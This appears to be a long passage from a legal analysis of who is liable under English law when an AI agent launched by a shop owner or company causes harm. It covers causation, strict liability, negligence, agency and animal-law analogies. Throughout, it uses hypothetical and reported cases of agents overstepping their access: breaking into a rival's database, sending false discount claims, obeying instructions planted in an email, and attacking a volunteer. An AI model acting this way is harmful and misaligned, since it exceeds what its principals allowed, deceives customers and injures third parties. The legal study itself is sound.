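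In *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* (2003), the High Court applied the test to a mechanical failure. A tyre exploded on a milk tanker on the M5 motorway. Debris broke off part of the spray guard, which knocked off a safety rail, which sheared a delivery pipe. About 4,000 litres of milk escaped, and some reached a brook through roadside drains. The company's technical director said he had never seen a blow-out detach that rail. Lady Justice Hale held that the blow-out did not break the chain of causation, because blow-outs are ordinary events and everything else followed from operating the tanker on that road. The company still won its appeal, subject to the agency asking for a further hearing. The statute had a defence for emergencies, and the court assumed that the driver had pulled over to avoid danger to life.

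Suppose a fuel merchant launches an agent to manage stock and lets it operate the valves on a diesel tank. The agent misreads a delivery note, opens a valve and pollutes a river. The merchant clearly did something by launching the agent and connecting it to the valves. The error resembles the burst tyre, since it arose from the operation itself. The merchant could not escape liability by showing that nobody had ever seen an agent make that exact series of mistakes.

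The merchant might be guilty even if the agent opened the valve because of an instruction a stranger had planted in an email. Under the textbook rule on intervening acts, the stranger's free, deliberate and informed act would break the chain of causation. Under *Empress Car*, it would do so only if it was extraordinary, and planted instructions are now a well-known hazard of using agents. The same attack could therefore relieve a launcher of liability for one crime but leave them guilty of another. The Lords accepted this kind of difference in *Kennedy*, where they said *Empress Car* had not laid down general rules of causation. Its approach applies to offences meant to make people guard against interference.

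### What the defendant must have done

In *R v Hughes* (2013), the UK Supreme Court read the same word, "causes", more narrowly. Hughes was driving his family home in a camper van, properly and within the speed limit, when a car veered across the road and hit them. Its driver, Dickinson, who was exhausted and had taken heroin, died of his injuries. Hughes could not have avoided the collision. But he had no insurance and no full licence, and prosecutors charged him with causing Dickinson's death by driving while uninsured and unlicensed, an offence punishable with up to two years in prison.

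The prosecution argued that Hughes was guilty simply because he was on the road when he should not have been. The court disagreed, pointing out that if Dickinson had hit a tree instead, nobody would say that planting the tree had caused his death. A driver is guilty only if something in the driving itself was open to proper criticism and contributed more than minimally to the death. It need not amount to careless driving. Driving at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone could be enough if the driver would have stopped in time at 30 mph.

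The judges relied heavily on the fact that a conviction would have marked Hughes as a criminal killer for life. They thought Parliament would need unambiguous words to impose that label on someone whose driving was faultless. John Watson, writing on Oxford University Press's blog, objected that the ruling arguably negates the offence Parliament created. He reports that prosecutors in a later case said they considered that the offence, as written, no longer existed. The court itself had accepted that the offence might add relatively little to the other driving offences. This is a real drawback, but Parliament could have avoided it by writing the statute differently.

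*Robinson-Pierre*, decided later the same year, concerned a statute that did not mention causing anything. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, an owner was guilty if their dog was "dangerously out of control in a public place". Police officers with a search warrant broke down the door of a house. A pit bull terrier attacked them inside, followed them into the street and injured several of them. The trial judge told the jury that it did not matter how the dog had got there, and the dog's owner received 22 months in prison.

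On appeal, his lawyer relied on *Kilbride v Lake*, a New Zealand case about a motorist whose certificate of fitness disappeared from his parked car. The judge in that case held that nobody can be criminally responsible unless some other course was open to them. The Court of Appeal accepted that Parliament could impose liability even where no other course was open, but held that this statute did not do so, and quashed the convictions. According to Albion Chambers (2026), a group of barristers that took part in a later prosecution under the same Act, the offence requires an act or omission, "with or without fault", that more than minimally caused or permitted the situation. Keeping a dog behind a locked door that the police then broke down did not meet this test.

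A victim's carelessness does not necessarily help the defendant. *Dangerous Dogs, Postal Workers and the "Householder" Defence* describes a case in which a judge thought that a postal worker should have checked for a dog before putting their fingers through a letter box. The appeal court disagreed and applied the *Robinson-Pierre* test to the owner. A launcher would be unwise to rely on the weakness of the rival's password as a defence.

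The dog cases also help separate owning an agent from launching one. If an agent sits unused on the owner's laptop and a thief starts it, the owner is like the man in *Robinson-Pierre* whose door the police broke down. Starting the agent and leaving it free to roam the web is closer to letting a dog off its lead. *Robinson-Pierre* would therefore protect few launchers. *Hughes* could protect more, but mainly against serious charges where Parliament has used similar wording. On those charges, a prosecutor might have to show something wrong with how the launcher ran the agent, such as giving it access that the task did not need.

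### A false discount at the shop

Consumer law is a more realistic test for the shop owner than pollution law. Suppose the owner tells the agent to double sales, and it emails the shop's customers that a kettle "was £80, now £40". The shop has never charged more than £45 for it. The owner did not ask for the claim and never saw the email.

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a trader commits an offence by giving consumers false information that is likely to lead the average consumer to buy something they would not otherwise have bought. The prosecution does not have to prove that the trader knew the information was false. A convicted trader can be fined or imprisoned for up to two years.

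A court would probably reject an argument by the owner that the email was the agent's doing and not a commercial practice of the shop. The email went out in the shop's name, to the shop's customers, through an account that the owner had handed over for that purpose. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law across the UK, also rejects that argument. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal, even when someone else designed or supplied the agent. It compares this to responsibility for an employee. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, so a court could disagree with it.

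Causation is just as hard to contest, because the launch and the access to the mailing list contributed far more than minimally to the email. Parliament has given traders a separate defence of due diligence, which deals with any argument from *Hughes* that nothing in the launch was open to criticism. The owner must prove that the offence was due to a mistake, information from another person, another person's act or default, an accident, or some other cause beyond the owner's control. The owner must also prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence.

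*Tesco v Nattrass* (1971) shows that a similar defence once covered even a fault by a company's own manager. A Tesco store advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheap packs and charged a customer the full price. The store manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords acquitted the company because it had set up a proper system of supervision, and the manager counted as "another person" whose default had caused the offence.

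An AI agent is not a person, so the shop owner cannot blame it as Tesco blamed its manager. The owner would have to blame the false price on an accident, a cause beyond their control, or the developer, who is another person. In variant E, the owner could blame the stranger who planted the text. The consumer offence is therefore more lenient than *Empress Car* towards an owner who had taken reasonable precautions against planted text.

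The defence would probably fail for the owner in variant B, even though that owner has a complete answer to the hacking charge. The owner gave the agent the mailing list but no record of past prices, and read none of the drafts. Linking the agent to the shop's price records, or banning "was/now" claims, would have taken very little effort. An owner who had read that agents invent facts and did nothing about it would have an even weaker case.

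The CMA warns that, apart from any prosecution, a business may have to compensate customers and pay a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The fine is a civil penalty, which the regulator can impose without a criminal trial. This weakens the case for new criminal offences in this area, since a business can already lose a great deal of money without proof of intent.

### Proposals for a new offence

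No existing strict-liability offence covers the break-in itself, and two proposals would fill that gap. Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Starting from the Animals Act 1971, he suggests treating the user as the keeper of a dangerous animal, responsible if they knew their agent was dangerous and lost control of it. But that Act concerns compensation, and Krook does not work out the elements of a criminal offence. He also concedes that his test would probably involve foreseeability, since an agent may never have behaved dangerously before.

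He bases his case for reform partly on a count of outcomes in five scenarios, each with four parties. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds the party clearly liable in one, possibly liable in ten and not liable in nine. But the AI agent is one of the four parties in every scenario, and it accounts for five of those nine. A victim needs only one defendant in each scenario, so the count makes the gap look wider than it is.

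The other proposal appeared in 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face, on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in AI safety. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that whoever deploys a model should be liable for its actions under both criminal and civil law, as if they had carried them out themselves. If an offence requires intent, a court would ask whether the model had it. The proposal places responsibility on the party best able to prevent harm. For a hosted service, that is usually the company running the model, not the customer who typed an innocent request. A shop owner who runs an open model on their own computer would therefore be liable for its actions, unlike one who rents an agent.

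That second proposal still requires a mental element, but in the machine, so it is not really one for strict liability, despite its title. Several commenters thought it unworkable because they believed an AI system has no mental states, so the rule could never lead to a conviction. The author replied that a court could look at the model's written reasoning, its internal activity or simply the outcome. Experts would then argue about what the model "realised", and the trial could be harder than one about the owner's own messages.

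Krook's proposal would do more to simplify proof. Prosecutors would have to show that the owner launched the agent, that the agent broke into the database and that the risk was common knowledge. They would not need to distinguish the owner in variant B from the owner in variant C, since neither owner's private thoughts would matter. The proposal would not help in another of Krook's scenarios, where nobody can identify the user, because prosecutors would still have to prove who that was.

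### Testing the case for strict liability

Supporters say that strict liability makes people more careful, and simple arithmetic supports the claim. In the earlier illustration, an owner launches an agent 400 times a year with a 0.5% risk of a violation each time, so the expected number of violations is two. If every violation led to a fine of £5,000, the sum that magistrates imposed in the milk case, the owner would expect to pay £10,000 a year. A setting that cut the risk to 0.05% would save £9,000 a year, so a rational owner would pay up to that much for it even if no rule required it. But if the authorities caught only one violation in ten, the saving would fall to £900.

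The effect of strict liability also depends on the owner being able to do something to prevent the offence, as the Privy Council said in *Lim Chin Aik*. Shop owners can limit an agent's access and check its results, but they cannot retrain the model. Once they have taken every reasonable precaution, they can reduce the risk further only by using the agent less, so punishment discourages them from using agents at all. Parliament may want that for a very dangerous use, but it is harder to justify for answering customers' emails.

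One commenter on the forum post made a stronger argument for ignoring fault. If liability depends on negligence, a company may avoid investigating the risks of its own models because the results could be used as evidence against it. Strict liability removes that incentive. This matters most for large companies that run their own tests. A florist has few test results to hide but might stop reading the agent's log for the same reason.

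Another commenter repeatedly asked for a case in which existing remedies would deter too little and a new criminal offence would deter more. The post's author gave several examples, including a model that steals a competitor's research, and said that the present law is too unclear to deter anyone. The commenter answered that most of these cases could already lead to a civil claim, or to charges if someone had been negligent enough. This challenge is reasonable, but it assumes that victims find out and can afford to sue. A customer who overpays £5 because of a false discount will rarely find out or sue, which is one reason regulators exist.

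Any offence based on "common knowledge" has a problem with fair warning, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what would make them criminals. Everyone may know that agents make mistakes, but far fewer people know that one might break into a database. What counts as common knowledge can also change within weeks, so a lawful launch could become criminal without any change in the statute. A broad description of the risk would make a user guilty of nearly anything an agent did, while a narrow one would leave prosecutors arguing about what a reasonable person should have foreseen, which is the test for negligence. A published list of specific risks, with a date on which each takes effect, would be fairer.

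The most serious objection is the stigma of a conviction. One participant in the forum debate accepted that the owner of a dog that bites should pay the medical bills but thought it "deranged" to treat the owner as if they had bitten the victim. The court in *Hughes* had much the same concern. An employer who sees a hacking conviction on the record of the owner in variant B may wrongly conclude that the owner meant to enter someone else's computer, whereas a record of a fine for failing to control an agent would be accurate. Any new offence should therefore be separate from hacking and have a modest name, and prison would be hard to justify without proof of fault.

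Strict liability would also discourage harmless use, though probably more among some users than others. The forum author hoped to be lenient towards individuals and expected companies to pay fines that were small relative to their profits. A commenter observed that anyone running their own model would set up a limited company to take the blame. Businesses with lawyers would do this, but hobbyists and small charities might stop using agents or keep using them without knowing the risk. Limiting the rule to agents launched in the course of business would avoid much of this damage.

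### What due diligence could require

A due-diligence defence would partly answer each objection. Careful launchers would be acquitted, would know in advance what they had to do, and would still have a reason to use agents. In effect, it would create an offence of negligence in which defendants have to prove that they were careful. Reversing the burden of proof is easier to defend here than usual, because the launcher chooses the agent's settings and is normally the one who can keep its records.

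The most useful precaution is to limit the agent's access, for example to the shop's own mailing list, product pages and advertising account. The accounts themselves should enforce these limits wherever possible, because an agent that fails to follow a written instruction still cannot use a password it does not have. A written ban is still worth adding, since it takes little effort.

Spending limits work the same way. A separate card with a cap of £200 a month limits what the agent can buy and whom it can hire, whatever it concludes about how to raise sales. The bank should enforce the cap. Payments above a certain size, messages to people outside the mailing list and any new login could require the owner's approval. Asking for approval at every step would defeat the purpose of an agent, and the owner would soon click "yes" without reading.

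Logs should record what the agent read as well as what it did, because text planted by a stranger may appear only in what it read. The agent should not be able to edit the logs, and the owner has to read them. For a small shop, it might be enough to check a sample each week and set automatic alerts for anything involving a new website or an unusual payment.

A working stop should cut off the agent's session, logins and payment card together, along with any subagents. The owner should test it before the first real task. If the agent runs at night, either somebody must be able to receive an alert and use the stop, or the agent should pause when it meets something unexpected.

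According to SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law*, the CMA tells businesses to test agents before using them, correct problems the tests reveal and then monitor whether the agents comply with consumer law. A court could treat that advice as a starting point for deciding what is reasonable, while expecting less of a shop with two employees than of a supermarket chain.

The forum author distrusts defences of this kind because they can reward "bureaucratic processes" that make a company blameless without reducing harm. *Tesco v Nattrass* gives some support to that worry, since the company escaped liability because it had a good system on paper, even though nobody had made the required check. The defence should therefore require proof that the precautions were working when the offence occurred. A written policy and an unread log should not be enough, but an owner who can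 show a restricted account, a recent test of the stop mechanism and an alert that they acted on within minutes should succeed, even if the agent still caused harm.

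## Paying for harm under civil law

The restricted account and logs that could save an owner from a strict-liability conviction would also help if the rival sued for money, because many civil claims against a launcher depend on whether they took reasonable care. The rival does not have to prove what the owner was thinking. In England, the rival's harder task is often finding a type of claim that covers the loss.

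### Negligence

A negligence claim requires a duty of care and a breach that caused a foreseeable loss. The standard is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, and inexperience does not lower it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. Someone launching an agent for the first time can expect much the same treatment.

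The owner in variant B is therefore easier to hold liable in negligence than to convict of a crime, because the owner was careless if a reasonable shopkeeper would have thought of a break-in and guarded against it. The owner in variant C had read the warnings and can hardly call the danger unforeseeable, so liability would depend on what precautions the owner then took.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 gives some guidance on precautions, mostly for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists failings that the taskforce thought could be negligent, including choosing an unsuitable model and not testing its output. Such checks are hard to carry out on an unpredictable system. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the taskforce expected courts to accept in some cases that only a limited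 amount of checking is reasonable, and to decide in others that the professional should not have used AI at all. A court could similarly find that launching an agent with a payment card and open web access was itself careless if nobody at the shop using it could supervise it.

The duty of care is a greater obstacle for the rival. If the agent steers a delivery robot through a neighbour's window, the owner clearly owes the neighbour a duty. But English law generally requires a special relationship for purely financial loss, one in which the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant. The shop owner has no such relationship with the rival, who may therefore lose a negligence claim over customers who left after the break-in, even if the owner was plainly careless. Corrupted records are a borderline case because English judges have been reluctant to treat data as physical property.

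*Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2026) mentions a real agent in Australia that improperly moved its user, Andrew, up the queue for gym classes. Somebody else presumably lost a place, but it is hard to see what duty Andrew owed them. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* applies the taskforce's reasoning to the Hugging Face breach and concludes that autonomy creates no "liability vacuum". That is right about autonomy, but even after a serious intrusion, the company whose systems the agent entered may have the same trouble establishing a duty, because its loss is usually financial.

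The rival has better claims outside negligence. Copying a substantial part of a database can infringe the database right of a business that invested substantially in compiling it, whether or not the copier meant to infringe. If the owner used the list after realising where it came from, the rival could also sue for breach of confidence. The customers might have data-protection claims too. But according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce left intellectual property, data protection and the economic torts (civil wrongs such as unlawfully interfering with a business) out of its statement. The taskforce's confidence in existing law therefore does not cover several of the claims that best fit the shop case.

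### The taskforce's statement

The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". According to HSF Kramer's description of the January 2026 draft, a system is autonomous if it can generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. Its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and its user has limited control over what it produces. A chatbot that only answers questions can meet this definition as easily as an agent that spends money, so the definition does not distinguish launching an agent from other uses of AI.

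In its draft, the taskforce considered whether a system that learns new behaviour might break the chain of causation between its developer and the harm, as an extreme natural event sometimes does. It thought that courts would be slow to decide that it did. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) sets out the final version, in which the taskforce accepted that autonomous acts resemble human decisions, which often break the chain, but observed that treating them the same way might leave nobody to hold responsible. It concluded that a developer or deployer, or both, would be "highly likely" to be liable for harm from autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on the system's capabilities, its level of autonomy and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

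The taskforce also concluded that where nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which usually means on the victim. Its earlier conclusion is consistent with this only if it concerns causation, meaning that once a claimant has shown that a launcher was careless, the agent's autonomy will not normally free the launcher from liability. Read more broadly, it would make launchers pay for nearly every foreseeable harm, however careful they had been. California reached a similar position by statute when it barred defendants from blaming the AI.

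The claimant must still prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thought courts could help in several ways. If a defendant failed to keep records, a judge can draw inferences in the claimant's favour, so an owner who deletes the agent's logs may make the claimant's case easier to prove. Experts can also rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards and compare the results.

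The final statement adds another method for cases with several wrongdoers. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes an example in which two waste plants, one run by human staff and the other by an AI system, negligently release equal amounts into a river. Together the releases push the pollution over a threshold that neither would have crossed alone. A court can hold both operators liable because each contributed materially to the damage. The same reasoning might apply if two shops' agents, acting independently, together overloaded a rival's website.

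The statement leaves some uncertainty because it does not bind any court, and its drafters knew of no case that had applied negligence to an AI failure. The taskforce acknowledged that courts may struggle to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable without developing the existing rules. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Society Gazette that people had asked about harm that occurs even though the decision to use AI was reasonable. He thought that in most real cases someone's decision to use AI causes the harm. This answers doubts about causation, but it does not help a victim when the person who launched the AI was careful. Strict liability for defective products does not fill this gap, because it covers AI built into a physical product but not software alone.

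### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability, which is civil liability for someone else's wrong, would fill that gap if it applied. An employer who did nothing wrong still has to pay for an employee's wrong if it was closely connected with the job. But the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the doctrine requires a wrong by another legal person, which an AI system is not. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, so if a shop assistant launched the agent without checking its access, the owner may have to pay for the mistake.

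Oddly, this means that a business could reduce its liability by replacing a person with an agent, even though its rivals would face much the same danger. Suppose a human sales assistant took the rival's customer list to increase the shop's sales. The owner would probably have to pay, because the assistant was trying to do the job, however badly. In 2020 the Supreme Court cleared the supermarket Morrisons after an employee leaked payroll data, but that employee was pursuing a grudge against the company. If an agent took the list to increase the shop's sales, the owner would not be vicariously liable.

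*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the American scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care. Applying the rule for employees would go further, because employers must pay for harm their employees wrongfully cause at work even when the employers themselves were careful. Parliament could make a business liable for an AI agent's conduct whenever it would have been liable for an employee's. A court would then have to decide whether the same conduct by a person would have been a wrong, which would be difficult for wrongs such as deceit that depend on what someone knew.

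The final statement recognises some duties that a defendant cannot pass on. A hospital that buys a faulty AI diagnostic tool cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say such duties may also arise in prisons, care homes and schools. These duties are rare, however, and a shop does not owe one to its competitors.

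### Borrowing from the law of agency

AI agents do not meet the formal test for an agent in the law of agency. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, one person must agree that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other must consent to do so. An AI system can produce the words "I agree", but it cannot legally consent because it has no legal capacity to take on obligations. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", with the qualifier "at present". Some scholars think this should change. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes updating agency law step by step, on the ground that nobody could design a complete framework from scratch.

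Kolt accepts that courts do not treat AI systems as legal agents and uses agency law only by analogy. In Kolt's example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 to invest and tells it to earn $1 million within a few months by selling through an online retail platform. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, which customers to target and how to market the goods. Human agents receive equally vague orders, and agency law requires them to make a reasonable judgment about what the principal (the person they act for) wants. They must stay within their authority and sometimes ask for clarification.

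An instruction to double a shop's sales does not reasonably include permission to break into someone's records, so the break-in would fall outside the authority the owner gave. By analogy with human agents, this helps the owners in variants B and C, even though the owner in variant C foresaw the danger.

Kolt describes two other rules that are less helpful to owners. A principal is liable for carelessly selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent if the harm was foreseeable. An owner in variant C who launched the agent with no added precautions would normally be liable under this rule. So would an owner in variant B who neglected basic supervision that a reasonable shopkeeper would have provided. A principal is also liable for conduct they ratify, meaning they adopt it afterwards. An owner who finds the rival's list in the agent's files and sends it a second round of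 emails has done something very close to ratifying the agent's conduct.

Kolt warns against copying agency law uncritically. A principal's liability for a human agent depends partly on how much control the principal has, so an operator might escape liability by not controlling the software. A launcher should not be better off for having ignored the agent's activity log. The rule on careless supervision avoids this problem and leads to much the same result as ordinary negligence.

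### Contracts that an agent makes

If the agent orders 4,000 kettles when the shop needs 40, the supplier's claim is for the price. That claim depends on whether the order binds the owner, rather than on whether the owner was careless. The taskforce left the formation of contracts by AI out of its statement.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can choose to enact. Any agreement between the parties on how to attribute an automated system's acts applies. Otherwise, an act is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The user cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. Under an optional provision, the other party cannot rely on an act that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user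 did not expect it.

Under these rules, the shop owner would probably be bound to buy the 4,000 kettles. Some shops order that many, so the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent had agreed to pay £4,000 for each kettle, the optional provision would probably protect the owner. Whether the owner had read warnings about agents makes no difference, so the result is the same in variants B and C. A private limit on the agent's spending would not normally help unless the supplier knew about it. A cap enforced by the bank, however, might stop the payment.

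Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar mistake under ordinary contract law in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the deals, and the majority held that it had no right to do so. Because the programs had no knowledge, the judges asked what the programmer on the winning side had known or believed, and found no sign that he had set out to exploit a mistake. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to an agent that works out its own prices, since the launcher may have had no belief about prices.

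### Keepers of animals

Attribution under the Model Law determines who is party to a deal, but it does not compensate a stranger like the rival. The law on animals is a closer model for this, because it already makes people pay for harm done by something that moves about and makes choices but cannot be sued. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) makes the same comparison, noting that dogs and AI systems are both objects in law, however much harm they can do.

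Under the Animals Act 1971, a keeper is usually the person who owns the animal or has it in their possession. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, must pay for any damage it does, whether or not they were careless or knew of the danger. A species is dangerous if people do not commonly domesticate it in the British Islands and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless someone restrains them, or if any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. For other animals, the claimant must prove all of the following:

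- The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
- That likelihood came from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that is normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew about the characteristic.

In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened a group of horses, which broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The keepers had not been careless, but the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two, because horses normally bolt like that only in particular circumstances, such as panic.

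Krook's proposal to treat users as keepers of dangerous animals conflates two rules, because it makes liability depend on whether the user knew of the danger. Under the Act, the keeper of a tiger is liable even without knowing that it is dangerous. Keepers of other animals must know of the danger, but knowing how the species behaves can be enough. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), the Court of Appeal held the keeper of a horse that reared liable even though the horse had no known history of rearing. The owner in variant C knew that agents sometimes enter other people's systems, so they could be liable even if their own agent had never done so before. The owner in variant B would be liable only if Parliament classed the agent as dangerous.

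An agent has no obvious equivalent of an animal's species. Classifying agents by their access would make more sense than classifying them by model, because access largely determines the risk. Launchers would also know which rule applied before they started.

### The Harvard framework

Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, also classify AI systems partly by how dangerous they are. Their other factor, which they call domestication, is whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for the system (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). The two factors together produce four classes.

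| Class | Danger | Accountable person? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong advice |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that ranks emergency patients |
| Fox | Low | No | An open model that thousands of developers have modified |
| Wolf | High | No | An ownerless agent that empties a crypto wallet |

In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock suggests different rules for each class. A bank's website could refuse any agent that doesn't carry identification of its owner, like a dog's collar, and a shop's website might let agents browse but not buy. Such identification would help the rival, who cannot sue without knowing whose agent broke in.

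The framework is less reliable as a guide to who should pay, because "domesticated" can mean either that someone controls the system or that someone can be identified as responsible for it. Weinstock classes the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer as a fox with no owner, and Farrar presents the Hugging Face breach as one version of the wolf scenario. Both agents were out of control, but their launchers came forward. If losing control of an agent changed it from a pit bull to a wolf, launchers would have a reason to give up control to avoid paying.

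Abandoned agents raise the same issue. Weinstock compares an agent still running after its task has ended to a stray dog. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) notes that nobody is responsible for harm done by feral animals. But under the Animals Act, a keeper who gives up or loses an animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes over. That rule would be sensible for agents too, since a launcher who forgets an agent can usually stop it more easily than the people it affects can.

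The comparison with animals has limits because a launcher chooses the agent's goal, such as doubling sales, and an instruction like "don't take no for an answer" may be part of the reason for the harm. Animal law offers little guidance on vague orders, because a person who deliberately sets a dog on someone is liable as an attacker, without any need for special rules on keepers. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) instead sorts cases by how the user and the system interacted, separating autonomous drift from pure tool use and from collaborative planning. Keeper's liability suits drift best. It fits less well when an owner revised the agent's plan line by line, because that owner helped plan what the agent did.

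People also understand horses far better than AI agents. A new model may behave differently from last month's, and its dangers may not appear until it acts. If liability depended on knowing the danger, the first people to use an untested model would have the best defence, even though they took the least understood risk. This is a good reason to impose strict liability for some agents based on their access, regardless of what anyone knew about their behaviour.

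### Why payment is easier to justify than punishment

After the break-in, the rival has already suffered a loss, which either the rival or someone else must bear. Punishment, by contrast, doesn't have to fall on anyone if nobody deserves it. Making the owner pay therefore requires only a reason why the owner should bear the loss instead of the rival. The owner chose to launch the agent, decided what it could reach and hoped to profit from it, while the rival did none of these things. Ordering the owner in variant B to pay damages also doesn't label them a hacker.

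Damages can be harsher than a fine because they match the loss, whereas a court can set a low fine for a small fault. One careless setting could therefore bankrupt a florist. Car owners usually deal with this problem through insurance. Insurance would let many launchers share the cost of rare disasters, and insurers could charge more for an agent with open web access than for one confined to a mailing list. But insurers may not cover a new technology, or may charge more than a hobbyist can afford. Strict liability would therefore be easiest to defend for businesses that give agents wide access, with a cap on damages if insurers will not cover the whole risk.

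Under such a rule, the owners in variants B and C would both pay, whatever they had been thinking. Under the present law of negligence, a careful owner pays nothing, and even a careless one may owe nothing for purely financial loss. When the owner owes nothing, the rival bears the loss despite never having chosen to use an agent.

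## Chains of delegation through people and agents

In the shop case, one owner chose the goal, launched the agent and kept the profits. In a larger business, different people may do each of these things, and the agent may pass part of its task to a stranger or to someone else's agent. Each extra link gives someone a reason to attribute the harmful act to another person.

### Inside a company

Suppose the shop grows into a chain run by a limited company. The sales director decides that sales must double, a marketing assistant types the goal and launches the agent, and the company takes the profits. The agent breaks into the rival's database as before. The assistant set the agent to work on the company's behalf, so both the assistant and the company fit the definition of a launcher.

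English courts normally convict a company on the basis of an individual's guilt, so the individuals' liability has to be settled first. If the director wanted the break-in and the assistant knew nothing about it, the director is the perpetrator, having acted through an innocent employee and software. If only the assistant wanted it, the assistant is guilty and the director is not, unless the director found out and let it continue. In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), a court upheld the conviction of a car owner who might only have been a passenger, because he could have stopped the dangerous driving and did not. A director who watches the assistant's agent copy the rival's records and has the authority to stop it is in a similar position.

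Until recently, a company was guilty only if the offender was its "directing mind and will", which in practice meant a member of the board. A 2023 statute relaxed that test for economic crimes such as fraud, and section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the relaxed test to every offence from 29 June 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a company now commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The older test survives as an alternative, according to a commentary on Mondaq. Krook describes only that test, so his account of company crime is out of date.

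The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually running them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) says that the test is real influence over decisions, so a job title does not settle who qualifies. The sales director almost certainly does, but the assistant does not.

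According to the Mondaq commentary, a company is liable for a manager's crime only if the act was of a type the manager was generally authorised to do. The company need not have authorised the crime itself, such as breaking into a database. Finding new customers is a sales director's job, so using an agent to find them probably meets this test. Good procedures are no defence, and the prosecution need not show that the company stood to benefit. Slaughter and May point out that a company could even be guilty of a fraud committed against it.

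Section 250 still requires a senior manager who has committed an offence, and in a company the relevant knowledge may be spread among several people. Suppose the assistant sees the agent's emails offering a kettle that "was £80", while the director knows that the kettle never cost £80 but has not seen the emails. Neither alone knows that the agent is making a false claim. English courts have generally refused to combine people's knowledge to make a company guilty, but in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) an American appeals court let a jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. Even under that approach, it is hard to attribute to a company an intention that none of its employees had.

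Another group of offences makes companies responsible for crimes by junior staff. A large company is guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to stop this. But the employee must have committed the fraud, and Parliament has created no equivalent for hacking. This creates a poor incentive, because a company can reduce its risk of a hacking conviction by having junior staff launch its agents and telling senior managers as little as possible. The courts have had no chance to deal with such tactics. Slaughter and May reported in May that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version of the test.

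### Intention in a company's systems

An Australian theory called "systems intentionality" would cover some of these cases. The law professor Elise Bant argues that a company's policies and practices show its state of mind, so a court need not find one guilty employee. Krook suggests applying this theory to AI developers and treating a poor safety culture as recklessness.

The theory is at least as well suited to a company that launches agents. The company's system would include the standing instructions it gives every agent, the access it grants by default, and what its managers did after earlier incidents. If three agents had already taken competitors' customer lists, and the company kept the same settings because sales had risen, a court could infer that it meant to keep obtaining lists this way.

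The theory has less legal support than Krook implies when he calls it a standard of Australian corporate law. The main case, *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), was a civil case about a college that had dropped two safeguards from its enrolment process and left many people with debts for courses they never used. Two of the High Court's judges wrote the passages Krook cites, and the passage he quotes depends on senior people having authorised the system. An Australian statute goes further for federal crimes. It lets prosecutors prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

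Both approaches could mistake disorganization for purpose. If a company never noticed the three earlier incidents, a court should infer, at most, that its system was careless.

### When an agent hires people

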